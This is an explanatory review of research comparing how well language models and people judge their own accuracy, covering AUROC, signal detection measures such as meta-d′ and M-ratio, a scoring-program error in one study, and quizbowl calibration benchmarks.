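Cash and colleagues advise scepticism about Gemini's AUROC because the model recognised so few sketches. Only 28 of its 600 guesses were right, which limits the precision of the estimate. The 95% interval is 0.62 to 0.85, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for ChatGPT, which also made 600 guesses. Even Gemini's interval is probably too narrow, because the 30 runs used drawings by only five artists. So at least six runs must have used the same set, and the right guesses may have come from a few easy drawings.

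The per-run average of 0.83 is even weaker evidence. Eleven of the 30 runs had no right guess at all, so the researchers had to leave them out. Only one set of scores for the other 19 fits the published mean and standard deviation: twelve runs with one right guess, five with two and two with three. In most of these runs, the AUROC depends only on where the one right guess ranked among the 20. With the automatic setting in pROC, random ratings would have produced an average of a little over 0.7.

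In the Psychonomic Society's podcast, Oppenheimer likens Gemini to people whose grammar stays bad because they don't realise it's bad. Such a link between low skill and low awareness may be part of the explanation, but ChatGPT recognised as many sketches as people did and still overestimated its score afterwards by 3.6, compared with 0.5 for people.

### Estimates before and after the task

Research on people suggests that confidence judgments are better when made after a task than before it. In *But I Was So Sure!*, Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016) had volunteers work on anagrams and then decide whether a given word was the solution. Confidence was less closely related to accuracy when people reported it before responding. One proposed reason is that the two judgments use different cues. *Metacognition about the past and future*, a study of visual judgments, starts from the hypothesis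 that people base judgments made after a task on how easily the answer came, and advance judgments on their recent successes and failures. People may also know less about a task before doing it. Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, note that researchers have sometimes taken the poorer accuracy of advance judgments as evidence of an inherent limit. They therefore compare the two kinds of judgment under different informational conditions.

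In the sketch experiment, people's calibration error fell significantly, from 2.95 to 2.36 sketches. It also fell in the university quiz, though not quite significantly (p = 0.07), and stayed about the same in the trivia quiz. Gemini's error grew in all three experiments. ChatGPT's error more than doubled in the sketch experiment, grew slightly in the university quiz and did not change in the trivia quiz.

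The two Claude models complicate this contrast, because Haiku's error fell significantly in both quizzes, while Sonnet's fell in the trivia quiz and grew in the university quiz. Bittel writes that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations, but Haiku's average overestimate on the trivia questions fell from 1.6 to 0.5. The evidence that people improved is also weaker than this account implies. An earlier poster by Cash and colleagues reports that the drop in people's overconfidence after the sketches was not significant (p = 0.36). The article's significant result is for calibration error. People's estimates moved closer to their individual scores, but their average overestimate fell only from 0.72 to 0.49.

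A judge's estimate can become more accurate after a task even if the judge did not notice how the task went. After the task, people lowered their average estimate in all three experiments, and Haiku lowered its estimate in both quizzes, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs every time. Whether the change reduced the error depended largely on the first estimate. Sonnet raised its estimate by about one question in each quiz. This reduced its error on the trivia, where its first estimate had been too low, but increased it on the university questions, where its first estimate had been nearly right.

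People's change on the trivia questions shows the same thing. Before answering, they predicted 11.15 right answers on average, close to their actual 11.52, but afterwards they estimated only 9.69. Someone who guessed every answer would expect to get 11 right. The later estimate also contradicts their own confidence ratings, which could not go below 50% for any question and so had to add up to at least 11. Perhaps they counted only the answers they felt they knew and forgot that half of their guesses would be right. If every participant had estimated 11, their average error would have been about 1.8 questions, half of what it was.

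A better test of learning is whether the people or runs that scored higher also gave higher estimates. Cash and colleagues do not report these correlations in the article, but their means, standard deviations and t-tests imply approximate values. On the sketches, the correlation between people's estimates and scores rose from about 0.3 before the game to a little under 0.4 after it. ChatGPT's was about 0.3 before and 0.2 or lower after, but 30 runs are too few to establish a difference. In both quizzes, the correlation after the task was between −0.2 and 0.1 for people and every chatbot.

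Haiku's later estimates were closer on average, but they did not distinguish the runs that had gone well from the others. People's estimates in the quizzes did not distinguish their better performances either, but their scores varied no more than they would by luck, so there was little difference to notice. Only the sketch experiment shows people monitoring their own performance, and it involved just two chatbots.

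Comparing the experiments gives stronger evidence that Gemini judged its own performance poorly. After each task, it estimated that it had got 72% of the sketches, 75% of the trivia questions and 67% of the university questions right, but it actually scored 5%, 45% and 56%. People estimated 64%, 44% and 56%, and scored 62%, 52% and 52%.

No judge in these experiments received feedback during the main round, so "failing to learn" here means failing to notice mistakes without being told about them, which is separate from failing to learn from announced results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose contracts so that each model could complete about half of them, and told it the result of each one it accepted. Claude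 Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more selective and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The models that improved still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time.

### Do chatbots lack cues from answering?

Cash and colleagues interpret the before-and-after results with the theory of mnemonic cues, the signals that come from the experience of answering. A person who struggles through 20 sketches remembers the struggle and lowers their estimate. A chatbot that raises its estimate after 19 failures seems to have had no such experience. In the podcast, Oppenheimer cites this difference as his reason for thinking that AI lacks the feeling of ease or difficulty. In the article, Cash and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the results support the hypothesis and that Haiku deserves further study.

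Haiku doesn't fit the hypothesis well, but its uniform downward shift is weak evidence that it has such cues. The quizzes were also poorly suited to testing for them. Nobody taking the university quiz could remember the grades of an unnamed college's basketball team. People had to judge what was plausible, much as they would for a future event, so how easily an answer came to mind would have been little help.

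Another possible explanation for the rising estimates is that the chatbot could see more of its own answers by the second estimate. At the first, the conversation contained answers only to the practice questions, and by the second it had 20 to 30 more in the chatbot's own turns. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing its own answer makes a model more confident. They asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave it a chance to reconsider. In one condition its first answer remained visible, and in the other they replaced it with "xx". When they gave no advice, the model's confidence in its first choice was almost perfectly calibrated if the answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high if it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck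 to visible answers more than to hidden ones.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either in the model's own turn or in the user's, so that only the apparent author changed. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models rated answers in their own turn an average of 18 percentage points higher. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for one version of Llama to 35 for one version of Qwen.

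If this effect also applies to estimates of a total score, chatbots should become more confident after a task, however well they did. In the Cash experiments, estimates rose in eight of ten comparisons, although ChatGPT's rose by less than a quarter of a question in each quiz. Haiku's estimates fell, but the effect varies so much in size between models that one exception does not rule out this explanation. The link remains untested, because Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities of answer tokens, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used much smaller models than the chatbots, and both asked about one answer at a time. A direct test would show a chatbot its own 20 guesses, present them as another player's, and ask how many were right.

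Other work looks for the supposedly missing signal inside a model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 answer trivia questions and then state its confidence. They found a representation of confidence at the line break right after the answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating. Copying it from a high-confidence question into a low-confidence one raised the stated confidence, and copying in the other direction lowered it. The representation also predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone did. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that answering leaves no usable trace, but they don't show that the model feels anything or that it can combine 20 such signals into a good estimate of its score.

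Newer models give mixed results. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they answered single questions. Across the two models and three subjects, ECE was lower after answering in five of six comparisons, and AUROC was higher in five of six. The clearest gain was in mathematics, where Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79. Working through a problem evidently gives the model information it lacked when it first read the question. On factual questions the gains were small, and many of the other differences were no larger than the variation between repetitions. These results count against the general claim that models cannot judge themselves better after a task, but Kale did not ask the models to estimate their total scores.

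Results on longer tasks look more like those of the earlier chatbots. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied coding agents, models that work through a programming job in many steps. For 100 software tasks, they asked for estimates of the chance of success at several stages.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
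| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

None of the three drops in AUROC is significant on its own, but reviewing finished code clearly did not help much. A fresh copy of the model made each estimate and was shown the code as another agent's work, so the layout of the chat can't fully explain this overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewer's confidence. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates, and for Gemini and Claude it lowered them more on the failed tasks than on the successful ones. A wrong guess at a sketch, such as "owl", may raise a chatbot's confidence in the same way, because the guess looks plausible once the model has written it down.

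A missing cue is therefore only one possible cause. The layout of the chat and the plausibility of finished answers could produce the same pattern even in a model that has an internal signal of its own uncertainty. The before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes, because the chatbot gains its answers and the experience of producing them at the same time.

### Claude Sonnet's low estimates

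Sonnet is the main exception to overconfidence. In the trivia quiz it predicted 14.11 correct answers and afterwards estimated 15.06, but got 16.16 right. In the university quiz it was very slightly underconfident beforehand (18.94 predicted, 19.28 right) and overconfident afterwards. Its calibration error was significantly lower than people's in both quizzes, both before and after answering. It also got the most answers right.

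Sonnet's estimates of the share of questions it got right were almost the same in both quizzes, at 64% and 63% before and 68% both times after. Its accuracy was 73% on the trivia and 64% on the university questions, so its confidence was too low on the first and about right or a little high on the second. ChatGPT's estimates were just as steady, between 76% and 78%, but its accuracy was 63% and 54%, so it was overconfident both times. Sonnet may have been better than ChatGPT at judging its own limits, or it may have tended to say "about two thirds", which happened to suit these quizzes. Two quizzes can't settle which, especially since the version changed between them.

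Coding results suggest that Sonnet's modest confidence depends on the task. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming problems, and every model was overconfident, including Sonnet 3.5. They also tracked the confidence of ten models during 499 longer code-repair tasks. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although several discriminated better after reflecting on their submitted answers. Only GPT-4o's overconfidence fell substantially.

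### Ordinary volunteers and marketed chatbots

Cash and colleagues point out that they compared average people with the best available models. Companies release the models that perform well and withhold the poor ones, whereas Prolific's volunteers include anyone who signs up. A chatbot that beats the average volunteer on bookstore prices may still do worse than someone who runs a bookstore. Cash and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would use people with exceptional metacognitive skill, such as experts in a subject. Barkan and colleagues make a similar suggestion, citing evidence that a small minority of people are well calibrated.

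The chatbots are also old. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash played the sketch game in mid-2024, and the quizzes date from early 2025. Gemini's score of one sketch in 20 reflects how well one inexpensive model read images then. Cash and colleagues argue that their findings are unlikely to depend on the versions they used, because they collected data over a year and a half and saw no obvious improvement in metacognition. But the tasks changed along with the models. Gemini's error in predicting its score fell from 4.94 to 1.57 questions between the two quizzes, which could be due to the newer version, the different questions or both. Testing whether chatbots have become better at judging their own performance would require giving old and new versions the same questions.

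## Comparing judges who differ in skill

In the trivia quiz, Claude Sonnet answered the most questions correctly and had the highest AUROC, 0.65 compared with 0.50 for people. But AUROC rises with skill at the task, as Cash and colleagues acknowledge, so knowing more trivia could explain both results, even if Claude Sonnet was no better at judging which of its answers to trust.

Rahnev measured the size of this effect in three sets of data from 970 people who did easier and harder versions of the same perceptual tasks. Their AUROC was much higher on the easier trials, with an average effect size (Cohen's d) of 2.29, where 0.8 counts as large. There is little reason to think that their self-knowledge was also better on those trials.

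### Evidence, d′ and the criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate skill from self-knowledge. For a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, the theory assumes that each sentence gives the judge evidence that can be expressed as a number x on a single scale. Positive sentences tend to produce higher values, but noise spreads the values for each kind of sentence into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two curves overlap. The distance between their centres is d′ ("d prime"), which measures the judge's skill at the task. The judge answers "positive" whenever x is above a cut-off called the criterion, c, measured from the midpoint between the two centres.

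Nobody can observe x, but the answers reveal both d′ and c. Let HR be the share of positive sentences that the judge calls positive, and FAR the share of negative sentences that the judge calls positive. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × (z(HR) + z(FAR))

A judge who answers "positive" to 84% of positive sentences and 16% of negative ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If a second judge, more inclined to answer "positive", does so for 93% of positive sentences and 31% of negative ones, d′ is still 2, but c is −0.5. With equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, the second judge gets 81% right instead of 84%, although both judges have equally good evidence.

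Confidence can draw on the same evidence. A value of x far from the cut-off makes the answer fairly safe, and a value close to it means that the answer could easily have gone the other way. If c is 0 and both kinds of sentence are equally common, the chance that an answer is right is

1 / (1 + e^(−d′ × |x|))

Evidence one standard deviation from the cut-off therefore justifies 73% confidence for a judge with a d′ of 1 and 88% for a judge with a d′ of 2.

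### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Now take two ideal judges, D and E, who always state exactly this probability. They differ only in skill.

| | Judge D | Judge E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d′ | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 84% |
| Share of answers with at least 80% confidence | 22% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Meta-d′ | 1 | 2 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 1 |

Both judges give the best confidence ratings the available evidence allows. Yet E's AUROC is 0.14 higher than D's, a gap almost as large as Sonnet's lead over people on the trivia questions.

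Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the confidence ratings that a real judge gave. To find it, an analyst calculates d′ and c from the real judge's answers, then counts how often each confidence level accompanied right and wrong answers. A computer then tries different values of d′ for the ideal judge, keeping its criterion in the same relative position as the real judge's. The ideal judge also has cut-offs that divide the evidence into confidence levels. Meta-d′ is the value that makes the observed ratings most probable. Dividing it by the real judge's d′ gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency.

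Suppose a judge F has a d′ of 2, like E, but F's confidence separates right from wrong answers only as well as D's, with an AUROC of 0.66. An ideal judge would need a d′ of only 1 to reach that AUROC, so F's meta-d′ is 1 and its M-ratio is 0.5. D made full use of its weak evidence. F had stronger evidence but used it poorly, so its AUROC is no higher than D's.

An M-ratio below 1 normally suggests that the confidence ratings did not reflect some of the evidence behind the answers. A value above 1 is possible if the judge gains more information after answering. Rahnev warns against relying on these interpretations, because mixing easy and hard questions can also raise the ratio. For example, the earlier quiz player who could tell known answers from guesses had 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.83. An ideal judge with the same accuracy on questions of uniform difficulty would have an AUROC of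 only 0.71, so the player's M-ratio would be well above 1.

The M-ratio removes most of the influence of skill. In Rahnev's data, the difference in M-ratio between hard and easy trials had an effect size of −0.18, a slight overcorrection. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, also found a weak dependence on skill that researchers might tolerate, and poor agreement between repeated measurements at the usual numbers of trials. The ratio is also unstable when d′ is small, because it divides by d′. Rahnev advises aiming for a d′ above 1, the level that corresponds to about 69% correct.

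### Three models on three two-choice tasks

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences for sentiment and 10,000 for each of the other tasks, one sentence per conversation.

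| Task and model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment: GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing: GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the": GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

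All nine M-ratios were significantly below 1, so every model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones less well than its performance on the task would predict. The three models were equally skilled on the sentiment task, where GPT-5 scored higher than DeepSeek on both AUROC and M-ratio.

When the task changes, AUROC can fall while M-ratio stays about the same. DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on the missing word, but its M-ratio was 0.69 on the first task and 0.71 on the second, a difference well within the margin of error. The drop in AUROC therefore reflects lower d′ rather than worse self-knowledge. GPT-5 shows the same pattern, and across the nine combinations of model and task the rank correlation between AUROC and d′ was 0.9.

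AUROC and M-ratio disagree in one comparison. DeepSeek on the sentiment task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 and 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 and 0.77), and both differences are statistically significant. An ideal judge would have an AUROC of about 0.92 with DeepSeek's skill on its task and about 0.83 with Mistral's. DeepSeek's greater skill therefore allowed a higher AUROC, although its confidence made less use of that skill, as measured by M-ratio.

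Low skill is only one of the reasons for low AUROCs in this table. Mistral's meta-d′ on the missing-word task was 0.86. An ideal judge with that d′ and a finely graded scale would reach an AUROC of about 0.64, but Mistral's was 0.55, probably because its ratings were coarse. Outside the sentiment task the models did not use the full scale, and Mistral used little more than two of its five points, so many right and wrong answers received the same rating. Coarse ratings affect meta-d′ less, because it is fitted to the rating levels a judge actually uses.

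In a second series of experiments, Servajean and Servajean tested whether the models act on their uncertainty when nobody asks for a rating. They told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in every task. On the missing-word task, its criterion was close to zero without a warning and moved to −1.43 or 0.77 with one, depending on which answer was risky. DeepSeek and Mistral usually moved in the right direction too, but less far, and sometimes not measurably. The warnings also changed GPT-5's d′ by up to 41%, so they did more than shift its criterion.

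### Setting human M-ratios beside them

Servajean and Servajean tested no people, so human figures have to come from other tasks, and these vary widely. In *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source*, the same participants had an average efficiency of 0.65 on a visuomotor task, 0.66 on a motor task, 0.84 on a visual task and 1.38 on a memory task. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* also reports higher efficiency for memory than for perception, in 24 people.

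*Metacognitive Deficiency in a Perceptual but Not a Memory Task* reports both M-ratio and d′. Healthy controls had an M-ratio of 1.01 on a perceptual task and between 0.85 and 0.93 on a word-memory task, depending on the statistical model. Patients on methadone treatment had almost the same perceptual d′ as the controls (1.15 and 1.17), but their M-ratio was only 0.67. M-ratio is best suited to comparisons like this one, where both groups do the same task about equally well.

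The models' range of 0.65 to 0.90 lies inside the human range, but this is weak evidence of who is more efficient. If the same people can score 0.65 on one task and 1.38 on another, the choice of task can decide the result. The models also had a much higher d′ in most cases, and their sentences surely varied in difficulty, which may have inflated their ratios. People's ratios also depend on how they approach a task. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* found that the M-ratio changes when people trade accuracy for speed.

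The format of the question matters too. In *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, people with high M-ratios for vision tended to have high ones for memory (a correlation of 0.31 in 96 people) when both tasks asked them to choose between two alternatives. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, suspected that differences in format had hidden such correlations in earlier work. They gave 181 people four tasks of 40 trials each, including a general-knowledge quiz, all with the same two-choice format and confidence scale. They had planned to use the AUROC, but switched to the M-ratio because performance varied between people and tasks. A fair comparison between people and language models would likewise need identical questions, answer options and confidence scales for both, with the difficulty adjusted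 until their accuracy matched.

### Questions without two options

Most questions that people ask chatbots have no fixed pair of answers. "Which city is the capital of Peru?" has neither two kinds of stimulus nor a cut-off between two responses, so d′ is undefined. An analyst can still apply the method by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus, and high and low confidence as the two responses. But then d′ measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, which is also what meta-d′ measures. Both come from the same table of counts, so their ratio must be near 1 whether or not the confidence is informative.

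*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains this problem and drops the M-ratios reported in an earlier version of the study. Those ratios had mainly reflected whether confidence varied more for right answers or for wrong ones. M-ratios can also be erratic. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Cacioli asked Llama-3-8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at two levels of numerical precision for the model's weights. The M-ratio for arts questions went from 0.61, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.54, the highest. The AUROC changed little, and the subjects' ranking by AUROC stayed the same. The paper treats the new M-ratio ranking as a real effect of precision, but d′ was below 0.9 in every subject, and the M-ratio has no clear meaning for open-ended questions.

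The replacement in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* is normalised metacognitive information, which Cacioli adapts from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. It asks what share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness disappears once the confidence is known:

normalised information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

If a is the judge's accuracy, the uncertainty before seeing any confidence rating is the entropy H = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a), in bits. The information I is the amount by which the ratings reduce it. Judges A and B in the earlier ten-question example were both 60% accurate, so H is 0.971 bits for each. A's ratings leave an average of 0.925 bits, a reduction of 5%. B's leave 0.361 bits, a reduction of 63%. With only ten answers, some apparent information would arise by luck. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracting the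 average information that remains.

This measure works for any kind of question, but unlike the M-ratio, it doesn't correct for the quality of the judge's evidence. Dividing by H adjusts only for how often the judge is right. The ideal judges D and E both have an M-ratio of 1, but their normalised information is about 0.06 and 0.19. A more skilled judge can therefore score about three times as high even when both have perfect self-knowledge, so comparisons between models of different skill need the same caution as with the AUROC.

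### A scorer that marked right answers wrong

Cacioli tested four small open models on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperature settings, for a total of 224,000 answers. Instead of stated confidence, Cacioli used the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, a measure of how readily the model produced it.

The main finding of the study's second version was that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. On TriviaQA, the ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of the ranking by informativeness. The third version, from July 2026, withdraws this finding because the program that marked the answers was biased against wordy models. It accepted answers that matched a listed name exactly or closely, but often rejected full sentences containing the right name. Cacioli compared its marks with 1,200 human judgments and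 found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

The corrected program also accepts an answer if a listed name appears anywhere in it.

| Model | Accuracy, old | Accuracy, corrected | Information, old | Information, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
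| Gemma-2 | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral's confidence fell from the most informative of the four models to the third. The rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions. Even the original result was weak evidence, because four models would fall into a perfect inverse order by chance one time in 24.

Marking errors can raise or lower the measured AUROC. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and the true AUROC is 0.80, but the scorer marks 15 of the right answers wrong. If those 15 are a random sample of the right answers, their confidence is typical of right answers, and counting them as errors lowers the measured AUROC to 0.72. If they instead have the same low confidence as the real errors, the measured AUROC rises to 0.90, because the right answers that the model was unsure of are no longer counted as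 right. Something like the second case probably happened with Mistral, whose AUROC dropped from 0.855 to 0.792 after the correction.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) had already identified length as a common source of such errors. Automatic scorers and methods for estimating a model's uncertainty can both favour answers of a certain length, and when they share that bias, the AUROC partly measures length. Errors unrelated to confidence also pull the AUROC towards 0.5, as the example with 15 random misses shows, so the paper is too generous in describing them as harmless noise that leaves the AUROC unbiased.

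Some of Cacioli's other results still held. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 made every model less accurate, but barely changed how informative confidence was for three of them. The measure also predicted how much each model would gain from answering only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Llama-3 base improved from 47.8% to 74.0% correct, and Gemma from 62.7% to 80.1%. Gemma gained less but was still more accurate, so a user may care more about a model's skill than about how informative its confidence is. The corrected figures are not final either, because 18.4% of the answers that the new program rejects are right, and this error rate still differs between models by a factor of 2.4.

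### Differences that skill alone could explain

The experiments by Cash and colleagues are fairly safe from marking errors. Most of their questions had two fixed answers, the Academy announced the Oscar winners, and the research assistants who marked the sketches by hand agreed on 99.6% of the guesses. Differences in skill are a bigger problem, and the M-ratio can't correct for them here because people's 52% accuracy on the trivia questions corresponds to a d′ of only 0.12. One can instead calculate the AUROC that an ideal judge with the same accuracy would have, assuming questions of equal difficulty and no preference for either answer.

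| Task and judge | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal judge | AUROC measured, pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Football: people | 61% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Bard | 57% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Trivia: people | 52% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 63% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 73% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| University: people | 52% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
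| ChatGPT-4o | 54% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64% | 0.62 | 0.52 |

On the trivia questions, Sonnet's and ChatGPT's entire lead over people could come from knowing more, without any better self-knowledge. Ideal judges with the same levels of skill would have led by 0.18 for Sonnet and 0.09 for ChatGPT, and the measured leads were 0.15 and 0.07. A mixture of easy and hard questions can produce values higher than these ideal ones.

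On the university quiz, equal scores hide a difference in the other direction. Cash and colleagues count Sonnet's pooled AUROC as equal to people's, although Sonnet got 64% of the questions right and people were close to guessing. Sonnet had more knowledge to base its confidence on but apparently made little use of it.

Skill can't explain why Google's chatbots had higher pooled AUROCs than people, because Bard was less accurate than people on football and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored below chance on the trivia questions. Both differences could be due to luck, though. Bard's was only marginally significant, and Gemini's is based on 22 questions that it answered in much the same way each time.

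The same calculation isn't possible for the Oscars, because each category had five nominees. ChatGPT predicted more winners than people did (58% against 41%), so skill may explain part of its higher AUROC (0.75 against 0.58). But Gemini predicted 68% of the winners and its AUROC was no higher than people's, so skill did not guarantee good discrimination.

Only in the sketch game were people and a chatbot about equally skilled, with people and ChatGPT-4 recognising almost the same number of sketches. People's average AUROC was significantly higher than ChatGPT-4's (0.83 against 0.77), but the pooled values did not differ significantly. The averages are probably the better guide, since pooling tends to understate people's discrimination. Leaving aside Gemini, which recognised one sketch in twenty, the comparison slightly favours people.

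## Quiz teams and a timed human tester: GRACE and ConfidenceBench

The volunteers in Cash and colleagues' two quizzes were close to guessing, so their confidence could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. Two other comparisons used people who knew more or could look things up, and their results differ. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced quiz players were better calibrated than GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small model from Mistral. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best two of 15 newer models scored about the same as a human tester.

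### Confidence without a number

GRACE is a set of 243 questions for quizbowl, an academic quiz in which players may interrupt the question by pressing a buzzer. Each question has at least five sentences of clues to one answer, which start obscure and get easier. During a question about Van Gogh's self-portraits, GPT-4o buzzed during the second sentence, answered "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points. A human team waited until the last sentence, answered correctly and won 10.

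Under this scoring, a buzz shows that a player's confidence has passed some threshold. At the last clue, with no opponent, the expected score from buzzing, 10p − 5(1 − p), is positive when the chance p of being right is above one third. Earlier in the question, waiting improves p but gives the other team time to buzz first. Players don't have to state their confidence as a percentage, but the threshold also depends on the opponent and on the player's willingness to take risks.

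The models could not interrupt a speaker, so the researchers determined in advance when each would buzz. They gave each model increasingly long portions of the question and had it buzz once its answer's token probability passed a fixed threshold, about 97% for the GPT models and 95% for Mistral. They chose these thresholds using older, easier questions, to give the models the best chance of answering correctly before an average player. People could notice during a match that the new questions were full of traps and become more careful, but the models' thresholds stayed the same.

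Early wrong buzzes therefore reflect the researchers' settings as well as the models' confidence. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar choice for a later quizbowl agent. Guesses with a confidence of 0.80 to 0.85 were often plausible but unstable, while those above 0.90 were much more likely to be right, and the developers based their threshold on this difference.

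### Ninety-three matches

Seventeen human teams played 93 matches, 55 of them against a model. Players who answered a survey averaged 5.5 years of experience. GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed wrongly more often per match than people did, especially early in the question.

Sung and colleagues show the wrong buzzes in a chart without giving rates. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for a later tournament by some of the same researchers, in which 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents played on mixed teams. People were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes, and the agents on 29.4%. Those rates cover buzzes at any point in the question, so some of the gap could arise if the agents buzzed on earlier and harder clues. With 10 points for a correct buzz and −5 for a wrong one, the average buzz earned about 7.0 points for people and 5.6 for the agents. Both averages were far above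 zero, so neither error rate necessarily means that the buzzing was reckless.

The models sometimes won matches despite their wrong buzzes. According to QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*, the organisers' results page for the GRACE tournaments, GPT-4o won 14 of its 18 games against people, GPT-4 won 9 of 18 and Mistral won 3 of 20. GPT-4o also had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than people in every subject, which is hard to reconcile with the general finding that models buzz wrongly more often and correctly less often than people do.

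A separate survey of fifteen players provides stronger evidence about people. They worked through 35 to 40 questions, writing down a guess after every clue and marking whether they would buzz. When their guess was right, they would buzz more than half the time on most questions, while the models stayed below 45%. When their guess was wrong, people were usually less likely to buzz than the models.

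These two percentages are a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at one cut-off. Bolder play would raise both, so it can't explain why people had more hits and fewer false alarms. In the sense used here, people showed better discrimination, although Sung and colleagues call it calibration.

Most of the players, though not the best, fit the paper's summary of people as less accurate than models but better calibrated. In the survey, the lower three quarters of players were less accurate than the best models for most of the question. In the live matches, the top quarter of teams reached more than twice the best model's rate of correct buzzes. Even with every clue revealed, GPT-4 answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 54%.

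### How CalScore weights a mistake

Sung and colleagues also propose a metric, CalScore, that penalises a model most for confident errors on clues that few people can answer. Their reasoning is that a user who does not know the answer is unlikely to catch the mistake. For each question,

CalScore = 1 − r(mean of (1 − hₜ) × gₜ × cₜ)

Here cₜ is the model's confidence after clue t, gₜ is 1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, and hₜ is the share of human teams that have already answered correctly. The function r rescales the mean from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better. A wrong guess at 80% confidence contributes −0.8 if no team has answered correctly yet, but only −0.2 if three quarters of them have.

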